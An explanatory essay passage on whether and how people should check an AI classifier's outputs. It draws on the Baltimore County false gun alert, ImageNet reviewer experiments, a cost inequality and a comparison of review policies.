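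Several people looked at the image before the police arrived. Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed it first and forwarded it, Matthews reports. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a county police official had reviewed and cancelled it.

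That should have ended the matter, but principals also received the alerts, for information only. At 7:17 Kenwood's principal reported this one to the police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description included neither the software's uncertainty nor the reviewers' decision.

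According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, paused the video to enlarge the picture, and didn't notice the cancellation until after speaking to the police. The state's inspector general for education later investigated and found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

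Accounts differ on how easy the image was. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag alone. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting had made the bag look like a gun, but Allen, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert's staff let the alert through, so the image wasn't obvious to everyone, but the district's reviewers, who had the authority to decide, correctly rejected it within two minutes.

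Trained reviewers corrected the model's confident error, but this didn't protect anyone because a second route to the police didn't depend on their review. In November 2026 four students sued, alleging that officials had no protocols to protect against false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The district and the company maintain that the original alert worked as intended.

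### Reasons not to check routinely

Checking a model's output costs money. Baltimore County set aside $560,000 a year, or about $5 per student, for Omnilert's monitoring service. The monitors dismissed 96% of what the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required a call to the police. That means fewer than one flag in 2,500 required a call. Some of the other flags involved replica weapons, so not all were mistakes, but reviewers who see so few real threats may find it hard to stay attentive.

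Reviewers also reject answers that are right. In the ImageNet experiment they turned down 8% of the correct labels to which the network had given high confidence. Whether that is a price worth paying depends on how common errors are. Suppose a share $e$ of the model's answers are wrong, a reviewer catches a share $c$ of those and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of the right ones, and a missed error costs $k$ times as much as a wrongful rejection. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, checking helps only if

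$$e > \frac{r}{r + k\,c}$$

At the experiment's rates of 43% and 8%, and if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, review helps only when more than about 15% of the confident answers are wrong. A decent classifier's confident answers are wrong much less often than that, so these reviewers would do more harm than good. If a missed error is 50 times as harmful as the other kind of mistake, the threshold drops to about 0.4%.

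Having a person check the model's labels can lower overall accuracy when that person knows less than the model. On the dog photographs, a rule that accepted every label with at least 50% confidence made the right decision 81% of the time, while people who saw the score did so about 76% of the time. People did better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which include many everyday objects. They were right 85% of the time, or up to 89% with a heatmap, compared with 81% for the best such rule.

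*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar failure. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers, and explanations didn't raise that figure. The more confident they were beforehand, the less often they adopted an AI answer that conflicted with their own. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people advised by an AI more accurate than they are could improve by always agreeing with it, which raises the question of why they should be involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

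That argument is strong for dog breeds but weak for images that people find easy. A person who can see at a glance that a photograph shows a stingray is more accurate than the model on that photograph, whatever the model's average accuracy. But it is hard to know which photographs to show a person.

### Three ways to choose what to check

Someone running a classifier could have people check every answer, only the low-confidence answers, or the low-confidence answers plus a random sample of the confident ones. To compare these options, suppose a model classifies 100,000 images. It gives 90,000 answers with high confidence, of which 99% are right, and 10,000 with middling confidence, of which half are right. It therefore makes 900 errors with high confidence and 5,000 with middling confidence. The table assumes that reviewers perform as they did on ImageNet in the top two rows of Nguyen and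 colleagues' results.

| Policy | Images checked | Confident errors caught | Other errors caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100,000 | 390 | 2,960 | 7,500 |
| Check low confidence only | 10,000 | 0 | 2,960 | 560 |
| Low confidence plus 2% of the rest | 11,800 | 8 | 2,960 | 700 |

Checking everything is the only policy here that catches a substantial share of the confident errors, but only about one in 19 of the confident answers that reviewers reject is wrong. The organisation would need a second round of review to avoid replacing good answers with bad ones. Reviewers should be far more accurate on clear pictures of familiar things. Even perfect reviewers would have to check 100 confident answers for each error they found, compared with two low-confidence answers.

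A person checking a model's confident answers would mostly catch absurd errors, such as a lynx labelled "park bench" or a meaningless pattern labelled "starfish". Most people would miss a confusion between two terrier breeds, or a wrong count of coffee mugs unless they counted the mugs themselves.

Checking only low-confidence answers, as in selective prediction, is efficient but by definition catches no confident errors. It misses fooling images, for example, and a Tyrannosaurus that a network classifies as a triceratops with high confidence.

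Random sampling is useful for estimating how many confident errors there are and learning what they have in common, so that engineers can retrain the model or send certain kinds of image to a person. It catches hardly any of the errors itself. A sample of 1,800 would contain about 18 errors. If the reviewers made no mistakes, that would be enough to put the true rate between 0.5% and 1.5%. With the reviewers in the table, the estimate would be about 8%, so someone needs to recheck everything they reject.

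A random sample of the model's confident predictions contains too few rare images to show how often the model gets them wrong, so it makes sense to choose some cases deliberately. These could be images that a detector flags as unfamiliar or that a second model labels differently, though two networks of similar design tend to make the same mistakes.

Answers with serious consequences are also worth checking. A school district can't have people watch every frame from 7,000 cameras, but it can have someone look at every gun alert before anyone calls the police, however high the model's score. By the inequality above, this check is worthwhile because false alerts are common and acting on one can be dangerous. Ideally, the reviewer should decide what the object is before seeing the software's answer, so that the two judgements are independent. That is difficult when the alert arrives with an enlarged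 picture of the suspected weapon.

Reviewing alerts can't catch the guns that the software misses. In January 2025 a student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, the system issued no alert before the shooting began, and the company has said that the gunman wasn't close enough to the cameras. Checking a random sample of frames with no alert would hardly help, since almost none of them would contain a gun. A district would have to stage tests with replica weapons, at different distances and in different light, to estimate how often the software misses a gun.
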